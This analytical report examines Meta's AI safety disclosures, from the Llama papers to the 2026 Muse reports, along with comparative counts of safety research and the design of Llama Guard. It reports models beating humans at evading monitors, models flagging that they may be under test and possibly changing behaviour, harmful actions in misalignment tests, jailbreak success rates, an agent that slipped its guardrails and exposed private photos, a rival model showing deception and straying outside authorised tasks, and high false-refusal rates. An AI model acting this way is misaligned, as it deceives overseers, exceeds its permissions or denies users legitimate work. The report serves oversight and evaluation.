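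Meta rated the risk of loss of control as moderate or lower, although some of the warning signs had grown. The model solved 24 of 42 hard software tasks at least once, just over the halfway mark that Meta uses as a checkpoint. It beat the human reference score on two of four tests of evading a monitor, up from one. Meta ran further tests and concluded that the model still couldn't carry out AI research reliably on its own. Meta also wrote that its numerical thresholds inform a risk rating "but do not by themselves determine" it. This allows Meta to use sensible judgment when a test is flawed, but it could also allow Meta to explain away an inconvenient result.

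Version 1.1 took harmful actions in only 1.1% of runs on the agentic misalignment test. This is one of the most reassuring results, but it is less solid than it looks because the model mentioned that it might be in a test in about 79% of runs. Meta adds that the model misbehaved in only about 4% of runs "even when aware". That is inconsistent with the 1.1% overall rate, since 4% of 79% is about 3.2% of all runs. The numbers would fit if the 4% described runs in which the model did not mention a test, which would mean it behaved worse when it gave no sign of suspecting one.

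### Refusal rates and their cost

Meta then tested the model with its safeguards in place. These are the shares of dangerous requests it refused:

| Requests | English | Other languages | With standard attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 97.7% | 96.0% | 96.8% |
| Chemical | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.4% |

On the biological requests in English, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 94.9% and GPT-5.5 69.2%.

Muse Spark 1.1 refused 96.8% of bioweapons requests under typical attacks, far above the Framework's example pass mark of 40%. If someone tries three attacks and each has an independent chance of working, at least one succeeds 94% of the time at a 40% refusal rate (1 − 0.4³), compared with about 9% at 96.8%. Real attacks aren't independent, but the gap suggests that a much worse model could also have passed.

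Hacking requests were harder to block. With all safeguards on, attackers who hid a jailbreak in the developer's instructions succeeded 2.8% of the time. For 3.9% of a set of more dangerous requests, an attacker who could adapt to the model's answers got at least one harmful reply in three. On one public test of harmful code, 12% of attacks still worked when the attacker could keep the conversation going. Meta acknowledges that jailbreaks remain unsolved.

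The safeguards also blocked legitimate work. With them in place, Muse Spark 1.1 wrongly refused 11.7% of harmless security questions in chat and 9.0% of harmless agent tasks. None of the three rival models that Meta tested exceeded 2.5% on either measure. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest chat rate of the three, at about 2.2%.

The report links the model's safeguards directly to its high risk rating, which is the best evidence in Meta's reports that safety findings affect a release. Meta was entering the API business late, and it shipped a product whose false refusals would annoy security professionals, the customers likely to notice them. Some of the false refusals may just result from poor tuning, however, and Meta says it is working to reduce them. It is also unclear whether safety staff had to argue for the safeguards, since the Framework requires them for a high-risk model.

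Meta judged the remaining risk to be moderate or lower in all three areas. It first gave the model to a small group of outside users, then released it through the API and as the model behind Meta AI. Meta doesn't explain how it derived a risk rating from a refusal rate. The governance section doesn't name the person who approved the release or mention any disagreement.

### Muse Spark's weights and Muse Glimmer

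Meta kept the original Muse Spark's weights private when it released the model in April, possibly for safety reasons. Without safeguards, version 1.0 reached the high threshold for chemical and biological risk, and some of the safeguards, such as monitoring users over time, don't work on downloaded copies. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* also acknowledges that the model was vulnerable to adaptive jailbreaks.

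But Meta also had a commercial reason to keep the model closed, and in October it published the weights of version 1.2. If safety findings kept the weights private in April, they delayed the release of weights by about six months. Meta might have justified the October release with the July cyber results. With the jailbreak in the developer's instructions, 5.7% of attacks succeeded against the model's training alone, so most of the resistance came from the model and not from the filters around it. Those attackers could only send messages, though, so the July scores don't measure how well the training would survive if someone with the weights tried to remove it.

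Muse Glimmer, the small open model of August 2026, is a much weaker test of anyone's authority. It has 30 billion parameters, and its base model is under the Apache 2.0 license, according to NVIDIA, so people can use, change and redistribute it with few conditions. A Hugging Face user already offers a model under a different name with Meta's Glimmer model card attached (arpecious, *Optime 30B*), so Meta could not withdraw Glimmer even if it found a serious problem.

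Glimmer may not have needed approval under the Framework at all, because it was probably below the limit of 10²⁶ training calculations and no more capable than Meta's existing models. A common rule of thumb puts training at about six calculations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word):

tokens needed = 10²⁶ / (6 × 30 billion) ≈ 556 trillion

That is an implausible amount of text for a small model. Glimmer was also probably less capable than Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta had released the month before. If so, its open release followed the rules and doesn't show how Alexandr Wang or the safety staff handle a hard case.

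### The Muse agent

The only safety delay Meta has publicly described was for a product rather than a model. The product, the Muse agent, known inside Meta as Hatch, went on sale in the United States on September 8, 2026. It can read a user's email, calendar and payment data, and it keeps working when the user is away. It runs in Meta's cloud, on a separate virtual machine for each user (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026).

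Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, told Reuters that the company had put off the launch in April to make the agent safer. He said the extra work had brought it up to the minimum standard for giving it to people (凤凰网, *扎克伯格推进“个人超级智能*, 2026, a Chinese version of the Reuters story). A week later, Mark Zuckerberg also said Meta had delayed Muse for months (Business Times, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months*, 2026).

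A delay of about five months is expensive when rivals are selling agents too. Meta also seems to have used the time for real engineering. Sheasha (2026) writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that most of the project's effort went into making the agent safer. The agent works inside an isolated part of the machine and never sees the user's real passwords. A separate program, Sentinel, checks everything the agent sends to the outside world, and the agent can't override it. Meta offers researchers up to $300,000 for finding flaws.

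It's less clear who decided on the delay. Shah runs products, Zuckerberg runs the company, and Sheasha is an engineer and vice president at MSL. None of them credits a finding by the preparedness or alignment staff. The problems may have been obvious to anyone who used the agent, since Sheasha writes that giving it the team's inboxes "didn't always work out as planned". Zuckerberg also had a reason to emphasize the delay, because he was arguing that AI companies already have strong commercial and legal incentives to be safe and don't need a coordinated slowdown.

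The launch is evidence on the other side. In the original Reuters report, Katie Paul describes internal posts from the same week. One employee said the agent had been so useful on a honeymoon that it was like a third participant. Others reported serious security flaws. In one case, the agent was asked to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, and it got around its guardrails and exposed a person's private iCloud photos. Meta launched anyway, though engineers may have fixed that flaw by then. Any employee who thought the flaw should stop the launch was evidently overruled or not heeded.

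Problems continued after the launch. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) reports that the agent did things nobody had asked for, and that employees worried it was mixing up conversations between accounts and exposing private data. These reports suggest that the minimum standard Shah described was low for a product with access to people's email. They don't prove that Meta broke a promise, because it had said from the start that Muse would make mistakes.

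Public criticism may get Meta to change a product faster than its own staff can. On July 10, 2026, Meta removed a feature of its image generator, Muse Image, that used content from public Instagram accounts unless their owners opted out. Meta said it had "missed the mark", according to Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* (2026). Risk review should have caught the opt-out setting before launch, so either reviewers missed the problem or someone raised it and was overruled.

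### Muse Wonder

Meta handled Muse Wonder the same way as Muse Spark 1.1, releasing it on October 12 after judging the remaining risk to be moderate or lower. Pogorelec reports that the model card also covers cybersecurity and loss of control, but mentions the high threshold only for chemical and biological misuse. It would be surprising if cybersecurity raised no similar concern, because Muse Wonder is more capable than Muse Spark 1.1, which had a provisional high rating in that area. Meta may have had better evidence by October, or the news summary may have left something out.

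Meta called Muse Wonder its "most aligned model to date" and promised a full report with more safety tests "soon", so customers could use the model before outsiders could check that description. Meta also recommends in the model card that a person confirm any irreversible action, such as deleting files, which is good advice but makes the customer responsible for the safeguard.

After releasing the model through its API and its coding product, Muse Code, Meta planned to bring it to the Muse agent, starting with paying subscribers. A staged release gives staff a chance to catch problems while the model has fewer users, but starting with subscribers also makes commercial sense.

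### OpenAI's shelved model

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on September 28, 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

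The OpenAI case involves a named safety leader, a failed test, and a model that customers didn't get, all of which are missing from the Meta cases. It doesn't prove that Jain made the decision, since the chief executive may have agreed at once. The comparison with Meta is also limited, because perhaps none of Meta's models failed.

### Did the safeguards work, or would nothing have stopped a launch?

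Meta has published a risk assessment for at least four Muse models in 2026, and released all four:

| Model | High risk not ruled out before safeguards | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark, April | Chemical and biological | Released in Meta AI |
| Muse Spark Contemplating, June | Chemical and biological | Released in Meta AI with the same safeguards |
| Muse Spark 1.1, July | Chemical and biological, cybersecurity | Released in Meta AI and through an API, with added safeguards |
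| Muse Wonder, October | Chemical and biological | Released through an API and Muse Code |

On a favorable reading, this shows the system working. Staff find a danger, engineers add protection, more tests confirm that it works, and the model ships. The high refusal rates support this reading, as do the false refusals that the safeguards caused. In its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta says it checked whether the existing safeguards were still good enough for a stronger version and found that they were.

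Meta released all four models. That record is consistent with excellent safeguards, but also with a skeptic's view that Meta was going to release the models whatever the staff found, and that the staff's job was to write up why it could.

Four approvals are too few to show whether safety staff can stop a release. If they had that power, and each model had a 20% chance of being bad enough for them to use it, they would still have approved all four about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Outsiders also mostly see the models that Meta releases. If Meta had quietly abandoned one in August, there might be no report of it. OpenAI's case became public partly because a newspaper wrote about it.

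The delay of the Muse agent counts against the most cynical version of the skeptic's view. If Shah and Zuckerberg are telling the truth, some results can hold up a launch at Meta for five months. But every employee who tries an agent that mishandles email can see it fail, and those failures would embarrass the company within days. Only a few specialists can recognize a biological risk, and the product may seem to work perfectly, so the company depends much more on executives listening to those specialists.

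The skeptic has a stronger case about the pass marks. Meta's example pass mark for bioweapons requests is so lenient that Muse Spark 1.1 beat it by more than 50 percentage points, and Meta doesn't treat its loss of control thresholds as binding. A model would have to do very badly before anyone had grounds to object under the written rules. Before testing its next model, Meta could publish the scores that would lead it to hold the model back, which would make an approval much more informative.

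## Safety disclosure from the first Llama paper to the Muse reports

Outsiders can judge Meta's releases only by what the company publishes about them, which has varied a lot since 2023. The first Llama paper had a few pages on harm, Llama 4 had no paper, and the first Muse report ran to more than 150 pages.

Length doesn't mean much on its own. A better measure of disclosure is how much a reader could check, which takes six kinds of information:

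- which tests the company ran
- how it ran them, in enough detail for someone else to repeat them
- the results with and without safeguards
- who outside the company tested the model, and what they found
- what went wrong
- why the company decided to release the model

Outsiders can check a company's claim that attackers succeeded in 12% of 500 attempts if it publishes the prompts, but nothing they find could contradict a general claim that it tested the model extensively.

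### Llama 1: public benchmarks

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, February 2023) described Meta's first Llama models. It reported tests for toxicity, bias and truthfulness on existing public benchmarks, so anyone with the weights could repeat them.

In the toxicity test, each model completed about 100,000 sentence openings, and software scored each completion from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). The largest model averaged 0.128. When the researchers added an instruction to be polite, respectful and unbiased, its average rose to 0.141, although the three smaller models improved.

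The first Llama paper tested for bias with pairs of sentences, one of which expressed a stereotype, by checking which sentence the model rated more likely. An unbiased model would choose the stereotype half the time. The largest Llama chose it 66.6% of the time overall, slightly less often than OpenAI's GPT-3, and 79% of the time on pairs about religion. On questions that people often get wrong because of popular myths, it answered truthfully 57% of the time, compared with 28% for GPT-3.

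The first Llama paper reported no red teaming, no outside testing and no tests of whether the models could help with weapons or hacking. The models had no safeguards, so there were no results with safeguards to report. Meta released them partly for safety reasons, hoping that other researchers would help reduce toxicity and bias. It gave the weights only to approved researchers, but someone leaked them within about a week. The models were probably too weak for the missing weapons tests to matter much, though nobody had checked.

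The first Llama paper was more open about training data than its successors. It listed every source and its share, such as 67% from CommonCrawl, a large collection of web pages. The Llama 2 paper mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. Meta has a public summary of Muse Spark's training data, last updated three months after launch, according to AIAL's *Muse Spark* (2026).

### Llama 2: safety training and red teaming

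Llama 2, released in July 2023, included models trained for chat, so Meta had safety training to describe. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) explain it in *Llama 2*:

1. People wrote dangerous prompts and safe answers to them, and the model learned to imitate the answers.
2. Raters compared pairs of the model's answers. Meta used their choices to train a second model that scores safety, then used those scores to train the chat model further.
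3. Engineers put an instruction to be safe and responsible in front of a prompt, collected the safer answers, and trained the model to give them without the instruction.

The paper includes results from before and after this training. On one benchmark, 24.6% of the largest base model's outputs were toxic, compared with 0.01% for the chat version. Meta released both versions, so outsiders could check the comparison.

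More than 350 people took part in red teaming, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, law and civil rights. Meta measured how many prompts that made the model break its rules each person found per hour. For the smallest model, this rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds.

Meta gave its Llama 2 chat models and several rivals about 2,000 adversarial prompts to measure how often their answers violated its content standards. Three people rated each answer on a five-point scale, and an answer counted as a violation if at least two of them gave it one of the two lowest ratings. Llama 2's violation rates were similar to or lower than those of the other models, including ChatGPT. But Meta warned that the standards probably favored its own models, which it had trained to follow them.

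Meta also reported that safety training made the model refuse more harmless requests. It collected 210 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a candy. As Meta added more safety data, the model refused more of these prompts, up to 27%.

Meta disclosed much less about weapons. It told the British government in October 2023 that its findings on nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons were "marginal and were mitigated", but it gave no scores. It also described a public test at the DEF CON hacking conference that August, a month after the release, in which more than 2,500 people attacked models from Meta and other companies.

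The paper describes one decision to hold back a model. Meta delayed the 34-billion-parameter version because it hadn't had time to red-team it enough, not because of a bad result. This was less of a setback than the later delay of the Muse agent, since Meta could still release one larger and two smaller models. But the paper disclosed which model was delayed and why, and none of the three Muse reports from 2026 describes a comparable decision.

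### Llama 3: two uplift studies

By July 2024 Meta was testing whether its models gave attackers any real help. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) reports two uplift studies, one on hacking and one on chemical and biological weapons.

The hacking study had 62 volunteers from Meta, half experts in attacking computer systems and half novices. Each volunteer first tried a hacking challenge with the internet but no AI model, then a different challenge of similar difficulty with the internet and the largest Llama 3 model. Neither group did significantly better with the model.

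"Not significantly" leaves room for a moderate effect. When a study measures 31 people twice, the smallest effect that it has an 80% chance of detecting (at the usual 5% significance level) is roughly

2.8 / √31 ≈ 0.50 standard deviations

The study could therefore easily have missed a smaller benefit to novices. Everyone also used the model second, after some practice. That practice should have made the model look more helpful than it was, so the lack of a clear effect is more convincing, though fatigue could have hidden a real benefit.

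In the weapons study, pairs of people spent six hours planning a fictitious chemical or biological attack, from acquiring an agent to delivering it. Some pairs had no formal training and others had a moderate amount. The control pairs had only the internet, while the others also had Llama 3 with web search, tools for running code, and hundreds of relevant scientific papers already loaded. Experts scored the plans for accuracy, detail, avoiding detection and likelihood of success. The study found no significant uplift from Llama 3, and Meta concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely.

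This is a good design, and giving people the papers and tools made it a harder test than a plain chatbot would have been. Meta said it had done a pilot study and a power analysis to make sure the sample was large enough, but it didn't publish the number of participants, so readers can't repeat the calculation above. The study also tested written plans rather than laboratory work. A good plan may still fail in the laboratory, and the model might help someone with a poor plan when an experiment goes wrong.

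Meta also reported violations and false refusals together, which makes each figure more useful, since a model that refuses everything has a violation rate of zero but is useless. In English, adding the Llama Guard filter to both the input and the output cut violations by 86% and raised false refusals by 102%. These changes are relative, so a model that broke its rules on 10% of dangerous prompts and refused 5% of harmless ones would have had rates of 1.4% and 10.1% with the filter. The paper's charts show actual rates but identify rival models only by number.

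Meta also disclosed some unflattering results, such as a 21.7% success rate for prompt injection attacks against the largest model. It published its cybersecurity tests as a benchmark so other people could run them.

### Llama 4: conclusions with few numbers

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 with a model card and a launch post, but no full technical report. In the card, Meta said it had used expert-designed tests to check whether the models could help someone plan or carry out a chemical or biological attack. It gave no scores and didn't state what it had found.

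For hacking, Meta did report a conclusion, that the models did not plausibly enable a catastrophic cyberattack. It said it had identified the abilities an attacker would need and had built challenges to test for them. The card didn't include the challenges, the pass marks or the results, so readers couldn't check the conclusion from the card.

In the launch post, Meta described an automated red-teaming system that simulates a moderately skilled attacker over several turns of conversation. The post's clearest figures were for refusals on debated political and social topics, which fell from 7% of prompts with Llama 3.3 to under 2% with Llama 4. Meta had published no figures on whether the model could help make a weapon.

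Some of the missing data appeared fourteen months later, in Meta's June 2026 report on Muse Spark Contemplating. One chart includes Llama 4 Maverick, the larger of the two released models, for comparison. Maverick scored 26.1% on a test of virology troubleshooting, about half Muse Spark's score. Götting and colleagues (2025), who designed the test, found that expert virologists averaged about 22%.

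The score doesn't prove that Maverick was dangerous, because answering questions is only part of making a weapon. Meta may have been unable to run this test before launch, since its designers published it later that month. But Maverick's weights were public, so people had good reason to want a biology score at launch.

### What the Muse reports added

The Muse reports of 2026 again give detailed results. For many tests, Meta reports separate scores for a "helpful-only" version without safety training, for the trained model, and for Meta AI with its filters on, which shows roughly how much protection the training and the filters each add. Meta also names the rival models this time, and includes confidence intervals and some of the prompts.

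Loss of control is a new heading, in line with the 2026 version of the Framework. Model behavior is also new and takes up 44 pages of the April report, covering flattery, honesty, privacy and cheating on tasks, among other topics. Some results are poor. In a privacy test that counted the worst of several attempts, Muse Spark disclosed 78.3% of the facts about users in at least one inappropriate context. Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse, while GPT-5.4 disclosed 5.1%.

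The report has a separate section on evaluation awareness. Statements that the model might be in a test appeared in 19.8% of Muse Spark's samples from public benchmarks, but in only 2.0% of those from Meta's internal ones. Meta found signs that this awareness had affected behavior in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities. It also acknowledges that a model with enough strategic skill could adjust its answers to make the whole evaluation look believable, and that behavioral tests alone can't rule this out.

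The July report on version 1.1 covers the model's behavior in more depth. According to its table of contents, Meta tested what the model does when its principles conflict, asked it for feedback on its training, and interviewed it about its own moral status. The interviews are weak safety evidence because a model can learn from its training data how an AI is supposed to talk about itself.

Outside testers also have a larger role. Meta published Apollo Research's finding about evaluation awareness even though it was awkward for the company. Irregular, the security company that tested the model's hacking abilities, described its work separately in *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, so readers don't have to rely entirely on Meta's summary.

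### Where the Muse reports are thinner

Meta's list of chemical and biological capability tests for Muse Spark includes knowledge tests, design tasks and tests of "bottlenecks", the steps where a real attacker would probably get stuck. It doesn't include an uplift study like the one for Llama 3, so direct evidence about what people can do with the model is missing. Uplift studies are slow and expensive, and Meta had already decided to treat the model as high risk before safeguards, so a study might not have changed the decision.

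The June report is narrower than the others and has no section on model behavior. Meta also assumed that Muse Spark Contemplating was about as good at hacking as the original Muse Spark. It reasoned that people could use the new version only through a chat window, without the tools a hacking agent needs. The argument is fair and Meta made it openly, but a test result would have been stronger evidence.

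Scores for the same model also change between reports. In April, Meta gave Muse Spark an average of 46.2 on a set of biological design tasks. In July it gave the model 39.2 under the same heading, which makes the improvement in version 1.1 look like 16 points instead of 9. Muse Spark's score on a jailbreak test also went from 44.6% to 25.2%. Meta probably changed the tests, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores moved as well. Earlier, the first Llama paper gave the largest Llama 1 model 53% for answers that were both truthful and informative, but the second gave it 48.7%. Comparisons within a single table are therefore more reliable than comparisons across reports.

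Meta also said less about its reasons for release in July than it had in April, and it named no decision-maker. In April, it had named the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk as the key decision-makers on the risk rating, and described a review with legal, policy, risk and compliance staff.

### What Meta withholds

In all three reports, Meta declines to describe its full set of chemical and biological safeguards because doing so "would weaken its protections". This is reasonable, since someone who knows exactly what a filter looks for can word a request to avoid it. Meta publishes refusal rates instead, and it could also let outside experts inspect the safeguards in confidence and publish their findings.

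It's harder to see why Meta withheld its figures on ordinary content safety, which covers subjects such as violence and child safety. In its April 8 post, Meta said that its report would detail "all of our evaluation results". But in the report's summary of content safety, Meta says it does not provide quantitative results, and says only that Meta AI met internal thresholds, which Meta set partly by looking at rival systems. The summary gives no reason for leaving out the numbers. Meta had published violation rates for Llama 2 and Llama 3, so the Muse report discloses less on this point than Meta did for those models.

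Some gaps exist because Meta hadn't run the tests. It did not fully assess whether Muse Spark could help experts develop new kinds of biological weapon, and said it would do so if a future release called for it. It also didn't test what happens when someone retrains the model to be harmful, because users had no access to the weights. That made sense in April, but it means the results can't show that releasing the weights of version 1.2 in October was safe.

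### Three weeks without the report

Meta launched Muse Spark on April 8, 2026, and dated the report April 28. People used the model for those 20 days while most of the evidence for its safety was unavailable.

Journalists writing about the launch did have a summary of the results. Meta included Apollo's finding in its launch post, and said in its post on testing that the results showed "strong safeguards across all the risk categories we measured". The full report was more mixed, with weak results on prompt injection and persistent jailbreaks, and harmful behavior by the model in nearly half of the runs on the agentic misalignment test. The journalists couldn't use any of those figures in their launch coverage.

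California's SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments by the day it deploys a new frontier model. The developer may redact details for reasons such as public safety, but must explain what kind of information it removed and why. Because the law requires only a summary, Meta's April 8 posts may have met the requirement.

Meta has published on time in other cases. The Llama 1 and Llama 2 papers came out with the models. The first Llama 3 models came out in April 2024 with a model card, and the paper followed in July with the largest model. Meta launched Muse Spark 1.1 in July 2026, on the date printed on its report. Publishing late does less harm with a closed model than with one that people have already downloaded.

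### Muse Wonder and the unpublished specification

Muse Wonder came with a model card that covers the same three catastrophic risks as the earlier reports. According to Pogorelec, it also lists weaknesses such as biased answers, errors in long chains of reasoning and poor spatial understanding.

Meta does not appear to have published the full report it promised "soon" by early December, nearly eight weeks after the launch. If it has not, the wait is already more than twice as long as it was for Muse Spark's report, and this model is more capable. At launch, Meta gave customers less to check than it had with version 1.1.

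Meta judges its models against an "internal behavior specification", which describes how Muse is supposed to behave. It also doesn't seem to have published this document or promised to, though the July report has a section on the categories of principle that Meta tests. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents of this kind.

Without the specification, outsiders often can't tell a failure from a policy. If Muse declines to criticize a politician, the refusal may be a malfunction or what Meta intended. The public learned only through a leak that Meta's rules had once allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. People outside the company would probably have objected much sooner if Meta had published the rules.

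Readers also can't rely on the reports to disclose failures. Meta promised in April that future reports would cover relevant incidents during development and early deployment. But it confirmed the incident in Irregular's testing only after the press had made it public. The full Muse Wonder report would be a natural place to explain what happened.

### Do longer reports mean safer models?

A longer safety report does not necessarily mean a safer model. Muse Spark needed a longer report than Llama 1 partly because it could do far more harm. A company also chooses most of its own tests, and can put a bad result deep in a long report where few readers will see it. The tests have changed so much from Llama 1 to Muse that nobody can compare the results to tell whether Meta's models have become safer.

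Detailed reports make mistakes easier to find. Readers can notice that a score changed between April and July, or that two figures about evaluation awareness are inconsistent. They couldn't do this with Llama 4 because Meta published almost nothing to compare. Publishing a bad score also gives a company a reason to improve it, although Meta might have fixed Muse Spark's weaknesses anyway.

A short report can also be better than a long one. Readers learn more about how Meta made a decision from the Llama 2 paper's single sentence about delaying a model than from several pages of high refusal rates.

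### Are open weights a form of disclosure?

Meta has argued that openness makes models safer. In its submission to the British government, Meta said that with thousands of contributors it could find and reduce risks more quickly. Outsiders with the weights can run new tests, look inside the model, and find out how easily someone could remove its refusals, so they don't have to trust the company's scores. Researchers who downloaded Llama 4 noticed that it behaved differently from the version behind Meta's published scores.

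But a model's weights contain no record of what Meta tested, what it found before release, or why it decided to release the model. They also don't include the filters Meta adds to its own products. Many outsiders lack the money or expertise to test a model themselves, especially for biology, where good tests are private and need specialists. Outsiders also can't start testing until after the release, which is too late to prevent it.

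Documentation for open models can be brief. A copy of the model card for Meta's small open model, posted as *Muse Glimmer 30B*, covers content safety, agent risks and privacy in about a line each, and rates chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. That may be enough for a small model that adds little danger. For a large model, readers need both the weights and a report, because people can use the weights to check the report's claims.

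### The generations compared

The Muse column covers Muse Spark and version 1.1. Muse Wonder's full report is still to come.

| | Llama 1 | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Llama 4 | Muse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Toxicity, bias, truthfulness | Also violations and red teaming | Also uplift for hacking and weapons | Named risk areas, few scores | Catastrophic risks, jailbreaks, agents, behavior |
| Methods | Public benchmarks | Detailed, but with private prompts | Detailed, but with no participant count for weapons | Brief outline | Detailed, but with some private tests |
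| With and without safeguards | No safeguards to test | Yes | Yes | No figures for dangerous capabilities | Yes, except for ordinary content safety |
| Outside testers | None | Contractors, then DEF CON after release | Unnamed weapons experts | None with published results | Apollo, Irregular and others |
| Failures | Bias scores by category | False refusals | Prompt injection | General limitations | Prompt injection, privacy, misalignment |
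| Reasons for release | Help for researchers | Openness, with one model delayed | No significant uplift found | No catastrophic cyber risk found | Low remaining risk, with little on how Meta judged it |
| Full report | With the model | With the model | With the largest model, three months after the first | None | 20 days late, then on time |

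## Meta's published safety research

People who follow AI safety often complain that Meta publishes little research on it. By one count, Meta published 9 relevant papers between January 2023 and May 2026, while Anthropic published 46. By another, Meta published 124 between 2019 and 2024, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI ranked among the top ten companies. The counts differ so much mainly because they are based on different definitions of safety research.

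It helps to separate four kinds of work:

- reports on Meta's own models, such as the Muse reports
- protective tools that other developers can use, such as filters
- benchmarks, which let anyone run the same test on different models
- research on general problems, such as models that deceive their developers, interpretability, and how people can supervise models more capable than themselves

Meta has published a lot of the first two and some of the third. The complaint is mostly right about the fourth.

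### Nine papers or 124

The lower figure comes from the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the ratings project AI Lab Watch, compiled the original list of publications up to July 2025, and the institute extended it to May 31, 2026. A publication qualifies if it could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse of AI or from AI with the wrong goals. The list includes tests for dangerous capabilities and work on interpretability or on supervising stronger models. It excludes model cards, papers on hallucinations and research that mainly makes models more capable.

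| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

Meta averaged one paper every four and a half months, while Anthropic averaged slightly more than one a month. Of the other five companies in the index, Alibaba had four papers and the rest had none.

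The higher figure comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research. ETO's *AI safety* counts an article for a company if at least one author works there. ETO trained a model to find the articles. *Still a drop in the bucket*, also from ETO, describes the project's definition of safety as very broad and its totals as estimates, since the model sometimes picks the wrong articles.

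Meta ranks seventh among companies, one article behind Alibaba and 31 ahead of Robert Bosch, which makes car parts and household appliances. Bosch's inclusion gives some idea of how broad the definition of safety research is. Most people would count work on making a car's vision system reliable, but that work has little to do with whether a chatbot's statements are deceptive.

Gaps in the data may partly explain why Anthropic and OpenAI are missing from the top ten. Both post a lot of research on their own websites, where academic databases can miss it. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, a large open database, and had to collect them from the company's site. ETO uses its own collection of articles, which could have a similar gap.

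Other counts leave Meta out. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found 80 papers on safe AI development but covered only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Delaney, Guest and Williams considered those three the leading developers, but noted that Meta would also be relevant by some of their criteria. *How much of AI labs research is safety* covers the same three companies, partly because others don't list their publications as conveniently. A reader of only these studies could easily conclude that Meta had published no safety research.

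Strauss and colleagues found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI from six universities and five companies, including Meta. They divided the credit for each paper among its authors, so a company with two of a paper's four authors gets credit for half a paper. They collected papers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites but not from Meta's. The totals in the last row below cover all generative AI papers, not just those on safety.

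| Count | Period | What qualifies | Meta | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2023–May 2026 | Work relevant to extreme risks, without model cards | 9 | 46 | 40 | 28 |
| ETO | 2019–2024 | Safety, very broadly defined | 124 | 76 at most | 363, apparently for all of Google | 76 at most |
| Delaney and colleagues | January 2022–July 2024 | Technical work on safe AI development | Not covered | Part of a joint total of 80 | Part of the 80 | Part of the 80 |
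| Strauss and colleagues | January 2020–March 2025 | All generative AI research, by share of authors | 64 | 62 | 969, for all of Google | 64 |

The Future of Life Institute's count is the best guide to research on extreme risks. ETO's count is better for judging whether Meta does any safety research, and Meta plainly does.

### Adjusting for size

Big companies are likely to publish more than small ones, so raw totals can favor them. A rough correction is to divide the institute's totals for 2023 and 2024 by the numbers of generative AI papers that Strauss and colleagues found. For every 100 such papers, Anthropic had about 29 papers on the institute's list, OpenAI 22, Meta 8 and Google DeepMind 2.5.

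Google DeepMind drops to last place because Google publishes so much on other topics. Meta still trails Anthropic and OpenAI, and its real rate is probably lower than 8, because Strauss and colleagues likely missed some of its other papers. The two sources cover different periods and use different units, so only the large gaps are informative.

Dividing by the number of safety researchers would be better, but none of these four companies gave the institute that figure. If Meta had 20 such researchers and Anthropic had 100, their output per person would be almost identical. Meta's list would then be short because it had hired few people for this work.

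### Llama Guard

Meta's best-known protective tool is a filter that other developers can download. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, describe a language model that reads a conversation and decides whether it is safe. Their instructions to the model have four parts:

1. a numbered list of harms, with a description of each
2. whether to judge the user's message or the chatbot's reply
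3. the conversation
4. the format for the answer

The original list has six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. The model first outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and if the output is "unsafe", it adds the numbers of the categories. The probability that the first word is "unsafe" also serves as a score, so a cautious developer can block messages that are only 30% likely to be unsafe.

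According to the paper, judging users' messages and the chatbot's replies separately was new. In its example, a user asks a harmless question about how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot's reply counts as criminal planning because it suggests stealing one from a zoo.

To make the training data, the researchers took opening messages from a public Anthropic dataset and had a Llama model write replies, some helpful and some refusing. Meta's red team labeled 13,997 message-reply pairs. The researchers then trained the smallest Llama 2 model for 500 steps on a single machine.

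The researchers also trained the model to apply whatever list of categories it is given. In some training examples, they deleted the category that the text violated from the list and changed the correct answer to "safe". If the list mentions only sexual content, for example, the model should label a request for an illegal gun "safe". Developers can therefore write their own rules without retraining the model, but it will not flag any harm they leave out.

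Llama Guard matched or beat existing moderation tools on two public benchmarks. There was less evidence of how well it detects rare harms. Only 89 of the labeled user messages concerned suicide or self-harm, and the researchers set aside a quarter of the data for testing. That leaves about 22 such messages, so a single mistake would change the score for that category by four or five percentage points.

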